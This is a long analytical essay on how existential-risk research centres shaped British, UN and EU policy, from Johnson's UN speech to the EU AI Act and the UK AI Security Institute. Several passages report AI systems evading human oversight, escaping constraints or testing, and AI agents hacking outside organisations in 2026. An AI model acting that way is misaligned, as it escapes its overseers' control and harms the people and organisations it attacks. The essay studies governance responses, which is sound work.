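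Boris Johnson, the prime minister, borrowed more at the UN ten weeks later. Johnson (2021), in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, began by saying that the average mammalian species lasts about a million years and that humanity has existed for about 200,000. If the million years were an eighty-year life, humanity would now be sixteen. He then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" on our being "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Both the calculation and the quotation come from *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, which Johnson did not name. Downing Street released the opening to the press in advance, so his staff presumably thought it was one of the best parts.

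The speech was about climate change. Britain was due to host the COP26 summit in less than two months, and Johnson wanted commitments on "coal, cars, cash and trees". He mentioned AI once, as a way to produce more food. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims, and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Johnson had taken a memorable image from the book and applied it to the smaller of these risks. He would surely have made the same demands without it. He also referred to Sophocles and Kermit the Frog, so a mention in the speech does not show that a source influenced British climate policy.

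### Concepts without a name attached

Johnson's government published its National AI Strategy on 22 September 2021, the day of his speech. In a passage on long-term safety, ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and it is non-aligned if it pursues aims that people do not want. Ministers also told the Office for AI, the unit responsible for the strategy, to coordinate assessment of long-term AI risks across government.

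This sentence comes closest of the British examples to what the centers had been arguing since 2005. It is also the only one that assigns a task to a named body, although the task is to assess the risk rather than reduce it. Its origin is by far the hardest to trace, because it names no center, and although FHI's researchers wrote a great deal about alignment, so did OpenAI, DeepMind in London and Stuart Russell in California. A connection to *Future Proof* is plausible, since it had been out for sixteen weeks, long enough to affect a late draft, and one of the organizations behind it existed to talk to officials. But a civil servant who had only read Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* could have written the same sentence. FHI could fairly claim some influence in that case too, but it would have come from a popular book rather than anyone's policy work.

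More recent official warnings have the same problem. A House of Lords Library briefing reproduces a peer's question about what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI controllable. The peer asked because the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Researchers at the centers have been describing that danger for two decades. By the time the peer asked about it, the concern had MI5's authority behind it, which probably carries more weight in Parliament than a citation of FHI.

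The hardest case is a Chinese essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party. The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and it raises the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from the same month, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

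The vocabulary can't be traced to a particular center. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, forty years before FHI existed. Bostrom did a lot to popularize the idea, and his book has a Chinese translation. Chinese scientists, among them Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in 2023. So the argument could have reached Chinese officials in several ways. However, the warning about models escaping constraints concerns things that AI systems have recently done, which Chinese readers could learn about from AI companies and the news. A ruling party also has its own reasons to fear a technology it might not be able to control.

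To show that the concept reached the essay through a center, someone would have to find a reference to the center's work in the essay, a distinctive claim taken from one of its papers, or a meeting at which its staff briefed the people who wrote the essay. Nobody seems to have found any of these. For now, the essay is good evidence that a concept the centers care about has reached a very influential place, but it reveals almost nothing about how the concept got there.

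### What citation databases find

Reading documents one at a time is slow, so many universities now use databases that automate part of the search. The best known is Overton, which collects documents from the websites of governments, parliaments, international bodies and think tanks. It picks out passages that look like references and matches them to academic publications by details such as title, author and date. A university can then look up a research center to get a list of policy documents that cite its papers. Full-text search can also find documents that mention a name without giving a reference.

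Among the British and American examples above, reference-matching would work best on the two footnotes to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which show the least about what officials thought. Walport and Craig referred to "Chapter 10" in the middle of a sentence. A full-text search for Toby Ord would find Johnson's speech if the database had collected it, but a search for the exact phrase "Future of Humanity Institute" would miss Mordaunt's, because she put the words in a different order. The AGI sentence in the National AI Strategy contains nothing for the software to match.

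Such databases also miss influence that leaves no reference. In Parallel Parliament's transcript *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a peer explains that Rees's book *On the Future* had encouraged him to join the Lords committee on extreme risks. If he had not mentioned it, there would be no record of what may be one of the more useful things that anyone at CSER did. FHI more or less planned to disappear from the record, because if its strategy worked, officials ten years later would cite others. According to Sandberg, it aimed to show that a neglected subject mattered, develop the first tools for studying it, and "hand it off to others as the topic matures".

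Hostile citations distort the count in the opposite direction. *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, by the trade association techUK, summarizes a 2024 report on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in which a Lords committee concluded that concerns about existential risk "should not distract policymakers from immediate priorities". A committee that wants to set a concern aside will often cite the people who raised it, and the software would record that citation the same way as one from a committee that agreed with them. This measure would also count Walport and Craig's paragraph as a success, if the software found it.

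Some citations come from people who already agreed with the center they cite. Overton treats think tanks as sources of policy documents, so a CLTR paper that cites FHI can count as policy influence for FHI, even though staff of both wrote *Future Proof* together. The centers' use of Mordaunt's speech shows how this can become circular. FHI researchers helped to write a report on resilience, Mordaunt, a minister, then told the country to pay attention to FHI, and FHI and its partners quoted her in their next paper. If the peer who admired Rees's book had later persuaded his committee to cite CSER, the citation would have looked like new influence, although the book had won him over before the committee met.

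The databases are still a quick way to find documents that someone should read. To make a fair count, someone would have to record where each citation appears, what the official used it for and whether the writer had ties to the center. For a field this small, that would probably take a few weeks.

### What a mention can prove

A mention can prove that a center's words reached an office by a certain date. Johnson's mention is the clearest case, because the million-year species, the eighty-year life and the remark about trouble all appear together in Ord's book, and hardly anyone would combine them independently. Specific numbers, examples and mistakes are much better evidence of borrowing than general vocabulary. Editors of old manuscripts reason the same way when they find an odd spelling error in two copies and conclude that one scribe used the other's work.

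A mention can also commit a government to a position. After September 2021, British ministers could not credibly say that the risk of non-aligned AGI was too strange for an official document, because one had already mentioned it.

A mention cannot prove that the official agreed, or that the center made any difference. Early drafts would be better evidence of the center's influence, as with the 2023 summit. If a draft of the National AI Strategy from May 2021 lacked the passage on AGI, and one from July included it with an official's note about *Future Proof*, CLTR and its partners would have a strong claim to have influenced the strategy. If the passage was already there in March, *Future Proof* cannot have been the reason for it, though CLTR and its partners might still have spoken to officials earlier. Anyone can request such drafts under the Freedom of Information Act, but departments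 may withhold papers about how they formed a policy. Under the normal twenty-year rule, the files should reach the National Archives in about 2041.

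## From recommendation to commitment to implementation

Getting a recommendation is harder than being quoted by a minister, because several politicians have to agree on a particular request and publish it. In the UK, most recommendations come from select committees, groups of MPs or peers who hold inquiries, hear outside witnesses and send their conclusions to the government. By convention, ministers reply in writing within about two months.

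A government's reply to a recommendation is a poor guide to what happens next. Ministers may accept a proposal because they were already doing it, or reject it and adopt something similar years later under another name.

### How often committees get their way

The usual base rate comes from Meghan Benton and Meg Russell, who studied seven House of Commons committees and published their results in *Parliamentary Affairs* in 2013. They classified recommendations by how much change each would require, compared them with the government's replies and looked for signs of later action. They also interviewed more than 50 parliamentary and government insiders. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees*, the government accepted around 40% of recommendations and implemented a similar proportion.

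That rate is higher than most people would guess, but many of the recommendations were easy to carry out. About 40% called for a small change or for the government to continue what it was doing, and only about 20% concerned its flagship policies. Around a third of the recommendations for significant change succeeded. Select committees made roughly 1,450 recommendations a year to central government between 1997 and 2010. By these figures, ministers carried out nearly 600 a year, so having helped with one is respectable but not rare.

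The study is of limited use here because it covered Commons committees, while several of the centers' best-known recommendations came from the Lords. More importantly, it measured whether the government did what a committee had asked, not whether it did so because the committee asked. The government would have done some of the 40% anyway. The figure is a reasonable starting guess for the chance that a recommendation becomes a measure, but it is probably too high for the chance that the committee made the difference, let alone one witness.

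### Two committees on AI

*AI*, the impact case study that the University of Oxford submitted for FHI's work, includes a section on how that work "changed policy regarding future of AI". Its evidence about Parliament consists of recommendations by two select committees and an all-party parliamentary group on AI. Ministers did not have to answer the all-party group. The government had replied to both committees by June 2018, and the case study covers effects up to the end of 2020, but it does not report what ministers decided.

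The first recommendation came in October 2016, when the Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute in London, to examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI. FHI probably influenced this recommendation. Its researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence in person, and FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project jointly proposed a commission like the one Mary Warnock had led on the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The MPs cited both his evidence and the joint proposal. They also cited Nesta, an innovation foundation, which had published its own case for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, before the inquiry began.

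The university's date for Cotton-Barratt's testimony, 24 March 2016, is almost certainly wrong. Parliament opened the inquiry only on 22 March, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, and the Science and Technology Committee held its first hearing on 24 May. The error doesn't affect the claim of influence.

Whether the recommendation concerned existential risk is debatable. The MPs listed transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety among the issues that needed attention, and they thought it too early for rules covering the whole sector. They came closest to existential risk when they said the commission should advise on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress. That remit would have allowed the commission to study human extinction but did not require it.

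The government published its reply on 16 January 2017 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, 2017). It never set up the commission at the Turing Institute. The day after the reply, the academics leading a joint Royal Society and British Academy project on data governance welcomed "the government's signal that it will draw on expertise" to find suitable principles and regulation (Royal Society, 2017). The project was already under way when the MPs reported, as a statement from that day shows (Royal Society, 2016). In June 2017 the two academies called for a new body to oversee the use of data, and that November the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

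The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was the closest anyone came to creating the commission. It advised ministers on the ethics of data and AI as a public body, but it sat within a government department and spent much of its time on issues such as bias and targeted advertising. The government closed its advisory board in 2023 and renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024. A generous assessor might call the Centre a partial implementation of the recommendation. FHI's part in it must be small, since Nesta and the two academies had wanted something similar and the academies' version was closer to what the government built.

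The second group of recommendations came from the House of Lords committee on AI. Nick Bostrom testified to the committee in October 2017, and it published its report in April 2018. The university credits FHI with informing two of the recommendations, one for more PhD places in AI and one for checks on how publicly funded research might be misused.

The government did pay for more PhD places. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) lists 450 new ones. They were part of the AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry that ministers published ten days after the peers' report and must have negotiated well before it. A review for the government by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had already asked for at least 200 extra places in October 2017. The peers welcomed the expansion of public funding so far and asked for still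 more places, with companies paying half through a matching scheme. Ministers did not mention that scheme in their answer on skills.

People are studying for these doctorates, but the committee had little influence on the decision to fund them, and Bostrom had even less. The places also have no clear connection to existential risk. Some of the students may have gone on to work on AI safety, but most will have learned to make AI systems more capable, which by FHI's own arguments could increase the danger if safety research does not keep up.

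The recommendation on misuse was much closer to FHI's concerns. The peers wanted universities and research councils to fund AI researchers only after the researchers had explained how their work might be misused and what they would do to prevent it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, agreed but said that its reviewers already assessed ethical issues and that "these existing processes" would take account of concerns about AI. An assessor would have to record this as an acceptance, although UKRI had promised no new rule.

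Ministers were blunter about autonomous weapons, on which FLI had campaigned since 2015. The peers asked the Ministry of Defence to bring its unusual definition of these weapons into line with other countries' within eight months, and the ministry replied that it had no plans to change it. The government readily agreed with the peers, however, that a general law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage. Such agreement requires no action, which is one reason acceptance rates overstate committees' influence.

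### The national risk assessment

Britain's system for assessing national risks is a fairer test of the centers, because it deals directly with catastrophes and because someone checked the results years later. The Cabinet Office compiles a classified National Security Risk Assessment, in which officials score possible disasters by likelihood and impact, and publishes a shorter version called the National Risk Register. For each disaster, officials have usually described a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe version still plausible enough to plan for. This method works well for floods but badly for extinction, since officials can exclude the worst cases as unreasonable and may dismiss the rest as too unlikely to plan for.

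Several groups asked for changes at about the same time. The parliamentary group for future generations wanted officials to look further ahead and to depend less on a single worst case. In June 2021 *Future Proof* called for a government chief risk officer, an independent institute for extreme risks and the regular use of "red teams", people assigned to find flaws in a plan. It also recommended more specific measures, such as screening orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences and keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

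CSER's requests were mostly broader. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to a Lords committee on extreme risks, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues recommended a "systemic approach" that considers how hazards combine with weaknesses in society, and more formal and regular horizon-scanning. They warned that plans "do not save lives unless their recommendations and provisions are implemented well". That September, in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) asked the Cabinet Office to name extreme risks as priorities in the opening vision of its new resilience strategy and to explain how its goals for 2030 fitted together.

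These are sensible suggestions, but it would be hard to tell in five years' time whether a government had adopted a systemic approach, whereas anyone can check whether it assesses risks over two years or five.

The government made its main promise in March 2021, when it said in the Integrated Review, a broad statement of security and foreign policy, that it would "review our approach to risk assessment" and write a resilience strategy. *Future Proof* came out more than two months later, so it cannot have caused that promise, though it may have influenced what officials did next. The Lords committee on extreme risks reported in December 2021, and the government responded in March 2022.

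In December 2025 the person who had run the parliamentary group's secretariat, writing under the forum name weeatquince, reviewed what had become of the group's successes. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025), they judged that the government had responded positively to many of the Lords committee's suggestions and that the changes since then were "incremental, although not transformative". The table combines that review with the other requests.

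| Ask | Promise | Result by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks further ahead than two years | Review of risk assessment, March 2021 | Officials assess some risks over five years |
| Rely less on reasonable worst cases | The same review | They appear to rely on them less |
| Let outside experts challenge the assessment | Promised in 2023, and more scrutiny promised in July 2025 | No public sign that the government kept the first promise |
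| Give a senior official charge of risk | New leadership for resilience | A Head of Resilience, without statutory powers |
| Include very unlikely, very severe risks | No specific promise | Supervolcanoes and AI catastrophe still missing from the public register |
| Change spending rules to favor long-term resilience | None made public | Unchanged |

The longer horizon is the clearest success, but it does little for existential risks whose probability stays the same from year to year. If a disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, its probability is about one in 5,000 over two years and one in 2,000 over five. The probability of every other steady risk also rises over the longer period, so the rare catastrophe does not move up the ranking. A longer horizon helps more when a danger is growing. An AI system or laboratory technique that does not exist today might exist in four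 years, and officials who looked only two years ahead could ignore it.

The change also left out deliberate attacks. In the 2023 register, officials assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years but still assessed attacks over two. FHI's biosecurity researchers were especially worried about the deliberate release of an engineered disease, which would count as an attack.

The register's omission of supervolcanoes is more worrying than the two-year limit, because they are the kind of risk a government might overlook without outside advice. AI is a more complicated case because, as weeatquince points out, the government funds AI safety research and discusses AI in its Chronic Risks Analysis and National Security Strategy, so it may take the danger seriously outside the register. The full assessment is classified, and officials may have added extreme risks to it that the public can't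 see. That possibility should make critics a little more cautious, but it should not count as evidence of success.

In 2023 ministers said they would create a process that "readily invites external challenges" from experts, industry and others. In July 2025 a government of a different party promised additional external scrutiny and red-teaming. A center could accurately list these as two commitments, but the second would hardly have been necessary if the first had led to a working process.

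The failure to change spending rules is probably the most important in the table. The other changes require some of officials' time and perhaps a few salaries. Rules that let departments invest in protection against disasters that may not happen for decades would take money from things that voters notice sooner, and they would need the Treasury's consent. Those obstacles are enough to explain why the request failed.

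The specific requests in *Future Proof* had mixed results too. The government has not founded the institute for extreme risks. In 2024 it issued guidance asking companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which is close to what the report wanted, but compliance is voluntary. In 2022 Britain joined the United States and France in promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The three governments described this as long-standing policy, so it is unclear whether anything changed. *Future Proof* also asked the government to update the definition of autonomous weapons, which the Ministry of Defence had refused to do in 2018.

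Of the six requests in the table, the government granted two at least in part, took a weak step towards granting another, and did little or nothing visible about the other three. This is close to the one-third success rate that Benton and Russell found for significant changes. Six hand-picked requests are too few to test that rate, but they give no reason to think that existential-risk advocates did much better than others who write to select committees.

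The parliamentary group's history shows how easily pressure can lapse between a promise and its fulfillment. By 2024 one person was doing all its work. That person went abroad because of a family emergency, there was no money for a replacement, and the group ceased to exist in March 2024. It registered again and resumed events in November 2025. Other organizations, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had kept pressing the government in the meantime, according to weeatquince, who concluded that "a government commitment does not a policy change make" and that more specific requests might have achieved more.

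### The Future Generations Bill

Advocates could also have tried to compel the government to act through legislation. Lord Bird, founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*, introduced a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill that would have required public bodies to set long-term goals, publish assessments of how their policies might affect people not yet born, and account for their spending on prevention. It would also have created a commissioner for future generations, which Maas and colleagues supported in their submission to the Cabinet Office.

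Wales had done much of this in 2015, so critics could not easily call the idea unworkable. But Bird's was a private member's bill with no claim on the government's time, so to get through the Commons it needed ministers to support it, or at least not oppose it. It lapsed there at the end of the 2021–22 session, and any later attempt would have to start again. The bill covered duties to future people in general, and existential risk was only one of the reasons for it, so even passing it would have helped the centers only indirectly.

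Scotland seemed more promising. In May 2021 the Scottish Government planned to appoint a future generations commissioner of its own, and the parliamentary group in London listed this among its main achievements. In a 2023 public consultation, most respondents liked the idea of a duty on public bodies to think about the long term but disagreed about whether a commissioner was necessary. The government then proposed adding the well-being of people "now and in the future" to its framework of national goals, which would encourage officials to think ahead without legally obliging them to.

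Sarah Boyack, an opposition member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own bill. In December 2025 weeatquince thought it unlikely to pass before the 2026 election and downgraded the Scottish result from medium impact to low. Four and a half years after the announcement, Scotland had no commissioner. The group's original claim accurately described the Scottish Government's plan at the time, but it would have been wrong as a forecast.

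### "Our Common Agenda" at the UN

The UN went through the same steps in public and on a larger scale. In September 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a set of proposals for reforming international cooperation. He argued that the UN should do more to identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks". According to the Simon Institute, a Geneva organization that connects researchers on the long-term future with diplomats, Toby Ord and staff from CSER and FLI helped introduce the concept through personal contacts in Guterres's office.

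The Simon Institute's account is not neutral, since the institute works with CSER and FHI and described the proposals as a rare opportunity in a post that also asked donors for about $4 million. But the account is plausible, because Ord had advised Guterres's office and diplomats are unlikely to have come up with the phrase "existential risk" in this sense on their own. The institute judged 17 of the 69 proposals directly relevant to its aims.

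A secretary-general's report has roughly the standing of a committee's recommendation, since the member states decide what to do about it. In September 2024 they adopted the Pact for the Future, with a Declaration on Future Generations attached. The pact is a commitment in the sense used here, though no court can enforce it. In its second paragraph, governments say that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks", many of them the result of human choices. They kept the centers' vocabulary, which Boyd and Wilson had little reason to expect when they searched the UN's documents in 2020.

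Guterres's practical proposals did less well, and those that would have reduced governments' control did worst. He wanted any sufficiently large global crisis to automatically trigger an Emergency Platform, which would bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and others to respond. This was the proposal most relevant to a catastrophe in progress, because a fast pandemic would leave no time for months of negotiation about who should meet. The pact dropped the automatic trigger. Governments agreed only to consider a procedure, asking him to draft protocols for convening such platforms and insisting on respect for national sovereignty.

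Guterres had also proposed a special envoy to speak for future generations. In the declaration, governments "take note" of the proposal, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without endorsing it. He could have appointed an envoy on his own authority, but he does not appear to have done so. The UN has been cutting posts since 2025 because it is short of money, so it is a bad time to create a new one.

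The Futures Lab and the global risk report needed less from governments, and both exist in some form. The lab is a small unit and network that helps UN staff use forecasting and scenarios in their planning. In July 2025 the UN published its first Global Risk Report, based on a survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries. Guterres had promised such a report every five years, but it won't be clear until about 2030 whether the UN will keep to that schedule. A survey of this kind mostly records what informed people already worry about, so it is not an obvious remedy for the centers' longstanding complaint that such people overlook the most extreme risks.

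The Declaration on Future Generations is the only one of the five proposals that governments adopted under its own name. They promised to take future people's interests into account in their decisions, but they accepted no new budget, deadline or legal duty. The Simon Institute had encountered the underlying difficulty in its first year of talking to diplomats, many of whom wondered why they should "focus on unlikely things" when so much already happening seemed dangerous. A declaration lets governments agree in principle without answering that question.

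The pact did lead to one body that could eventually matter for existential risk. In a digital agreement attached to the pact, governments called for an international scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts in August 2025. The assembly asked them to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks without recommending particular policies. The panel owes more to the rise in interest in AI after 2022 than to *Our Common Agenda*, which Guterres published more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

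Governments have agreed to review both the pact and the declaration during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to appoint an envoy and how hard to press for emergency protocols that governments have so far not been eager to adopt.

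## Laws and institutions in which the centers had a hand

Laws with penalties are harder to ignore than the UN's pact or Britain's resilience plans, which left governments free to do very little. Since 2022, legislators in Brussels, Washington and three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk or on the most advanced AI models. If the centers changed policy anywhere, their influence should be easiest to see in these laws.

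How large a gain each law represents depends on the standard. The table gives four, with a rough benchmark for each.

| Standard | What would count as large |
|---|---|
| Binding force | An official can compel a company or department to act, and refusing costs more than complying |
| Money | A yearly budget bigger than the $17.4 million that FLI itself spent in 2024 |
| Firms covered | Nearly all the companies building the most advanced models, wherever they are based |
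| Expected reduction in risk | The law makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely |

The last standard matters most, but applying it means multiplying three guesses: the chance of a catastrophe without the law, the share of that chance the law addresses, and the fraction of that share it removes. Suppose there is a 1% chance over a decade that an AI model kills everyone, that a law covers the developers responsible for 80% of the danger, and that it makes their models 2% less dangerous. The law then lowers the chance of extinction by 0.016 percentage points, which, with eight billion people alive, saves about 1.3 million lives on average. Someone who put the original chance at one in a million would calculate that the same law saves 128. People who disagree that much about the danger will not agree about the law, so the other three standards are more useful in practice.

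### The EU AI Act before ChatGPT

The EU's AI Act is the strongest case for the centers, because FLI lobbied on it from the beginning and published what it asked for. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, released its draft in April 2021. Officials had sorted AI systems by purpose, so that software for screening job applicants had to meet strict requirements and a spam filter did not. They had no rules for a model without a particular purpose, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace this gap to a white paper of February 2020, whose approach the Commission kept. (Boine had written a paper on the same subject with FLI staff, so theirs is not an entirely independent account.)

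FLI had commented on that white paper, according to its list of submissions. It published the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021, and six days later CSER published *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). One of FLI's examples was GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with violence, according to a literature note on the paper (*FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*). FLI argued similarly in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which discussed bias, leaked personal data and the burden on small European firms but not extinction. FLI was fitting its message to the aims policymakers already had, as CSER's staff would later advise researchers to do.

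The first change to the text went against what FLI wanted. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the member states' negotiations in the Council, added an article on general-purpose AI. Under it, selling such a system would not trigger any of the Act's requirements, because the system had no intended purpose.

FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) proposed draft articles that would require developers of general-purpose systems to meet the high-risk requirements as far as possible, foresee likely misuse, register their systems and let an outside body assess them before sale. It defined a general-purpose system as one able to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, pattern detection, question answering and translation. FLI must have taken this list from the Council, because Slovenia's exemption of November 2021 already had it. The governments'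 final text from late 2022 contains almost the same list, but this is not evidence that the Council copied FLI. FLI acknowledged that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already suggested a version of its recommendation.

France chaired the Council next, and in May 2022 it reversed Slovenia's position. Under the new position, developers would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements unless their instructions forbade high-risk uses. The timing is consistent with FLI having influenced the change, but other groups wanted the same change, and FLI borrowed much of its argument from one of them, the Dutch organization ALLAI.

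Opponents of the French proposal were much better funded. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group critical of corporate lobbying, draws on documents the group obtained under freedom-of-information rules. Google complained to the Commission that France's text "completely shifts the burden" to the original developers. Microsoft saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. In September 2022 the US government sent the Council a paper warning that duties on the original developers would be burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records that in October FLI published a letter in which ten civil-society groups, including the digital-rights organizations EDRi and Access Now, asked for binding duties on developers before their systems reached the market.

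The governments settled on a compromise on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. General-purpose systems would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, but the Commission would decide later which ones and how they would apply.

### What changed after ChatGPT

At that point the European Parliament was the only one of the three institutions without a settled position. According to Boine and Rolnick, its members took notice of ChatGPT and wrote much stronger rules, which they adopted in June 2023. Developers of "foundation models", large models that other companies adapt, would have to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing and register each model in an EU database.

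FLI was one of several groups pressing for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, published a brief with Timnit Gebru and others arguing that such AI must not be exempt, and more than 50 people and institutions signed it. Gebru was also among the fiercest critics of FLI's letter calling for a pause. Since FLI's opponents wanted the same rule, it is hard to argue that the rule depended on FLI.

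In July 2023, as the three institutions began negotiating a common text, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk 2023) set out FLI's updated demands. FLI now mentioned biological weapons and AI that could match human intelligence, but it still wrote at length about small businesses. That autumn France, Germany and Italy tried to block binding rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blames American companies for the reversal, but France and Germany also had their own AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

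Every developer of a general-purpose model now has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

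| FLI's request | First made in these papers | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for the original developer | March 2022 | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection for people who develop AI | March 2022 | Yes, through the EU directive that FLI had named |
| Assessment by an outside body before release | March 2022 | No. Developers are responsible for assessing their own models |
| No exemption for developers who forbid high-risk uses | July 2023 | Yes. The exemption disappeared |
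| Checks on customers throughout a model's life | July 2023 | No |
| An independent EU body for AI | July 2023 | Partly. The AI Office is a department of the Commission |

FLI got three of these requests in full and one in part, a better result than campaigners for resilience had in Britain. However, it did not get outside assessment of models, which would have restrained companies most because an outside assessor can refuse to approve a model, while a developer has a strong incentive to find its own model safe enough. FLI also failed to get customer checks, even though Microsoft and OpenAI favored versions of the idea.

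Before ChatGPT, the governments had accepted the category of general-purpose AI and the principle that its developers should have some obligations, but had postponed the details. The computing threshold, the AI Office, the separate fines for these developers and the duties that now require real effort from companies all came afterwards. ChatGPT is therefore the best explanation for the strength of the rules. FLI and its allies had proposals ready by then, as Kingdon expected of specialists, and they probably also made it harder to return to Slovenia's exemption. FLI's leaders wrote in their annual report that they "helped shape" the Act, which seems fair if it isn't taken to mean that they caused it.

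### The code and its enforcement

The Act is vague about what counts as a good test or a sufficient safeguard. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice in 2024 and 2025 to fill in the details, and companies can show that they comply with the law by following it. GovAI had an unusually direct role, since Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair for the part on systemic risk, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. FHI's influence was indirect, because GovAI had left it three years earlier. Developers of the largest models who follow the code must assess four dangers in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The provision on loss of control comes as close as any European rule to what FHI had been writing about since 2005.

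Companies also fought over the code. Its third draft was due in February 2025 but came out late, and in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time*, FLI's Risto Uuk blamed industry pressure. Meyer (2025) reported in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that legislators who had worked on the Act warned the EU might be diluting it to please the Trump administration. The third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional but kept assessing loss-of-control risks compulsory, so civil-rights groups lost more in the drafting than the centers did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the finished code, but Meta refused.

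The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine companies based anywhere up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

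By the first and third standards this is a large gain. Uuk estimated in early 2025 that the systemic-risk rules covered 10 to 15 models, a small number that included the leading ones. The EU has spent much less on enforcement than its powers would suggest. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), who have to check the work of companies with thousands of engineers.

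The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a more serious weakness. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The EU wrote the Act to regulate products on the market, so its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release. A model that escapes during testing may never have been on the market. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026).

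The EU has weakened or delayed other parts of the law. In 2026 it postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. Talks on the postponement at first collapsed over machinery and medical devices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, which FLI publishes. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates, even though the Commission had left general-purpose AI out of its draft and built the Act around high-risk uses.

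### Britain's AI institute

In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, the AI Safety Institute in November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release. No law requires companies to cooperate, and the institute cannot stop them from releasing a model that fails its tests.

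In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, which urged governments to build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do. The British government did roughly that two years later, when it set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. But other experts had made similar suggestions, and the more immediate causes were ChatGPT, the prime minister's interest in technology, and Ian Hogarth, an investor who became the taskforce's chair. Former center staff later worked at the institute. GovAI seconded researchers to it, wrote papers with its staff on how a company could show that a model is safe, and ran a conference with it in November 2024 for about 100 people from companies, universities and civil society.

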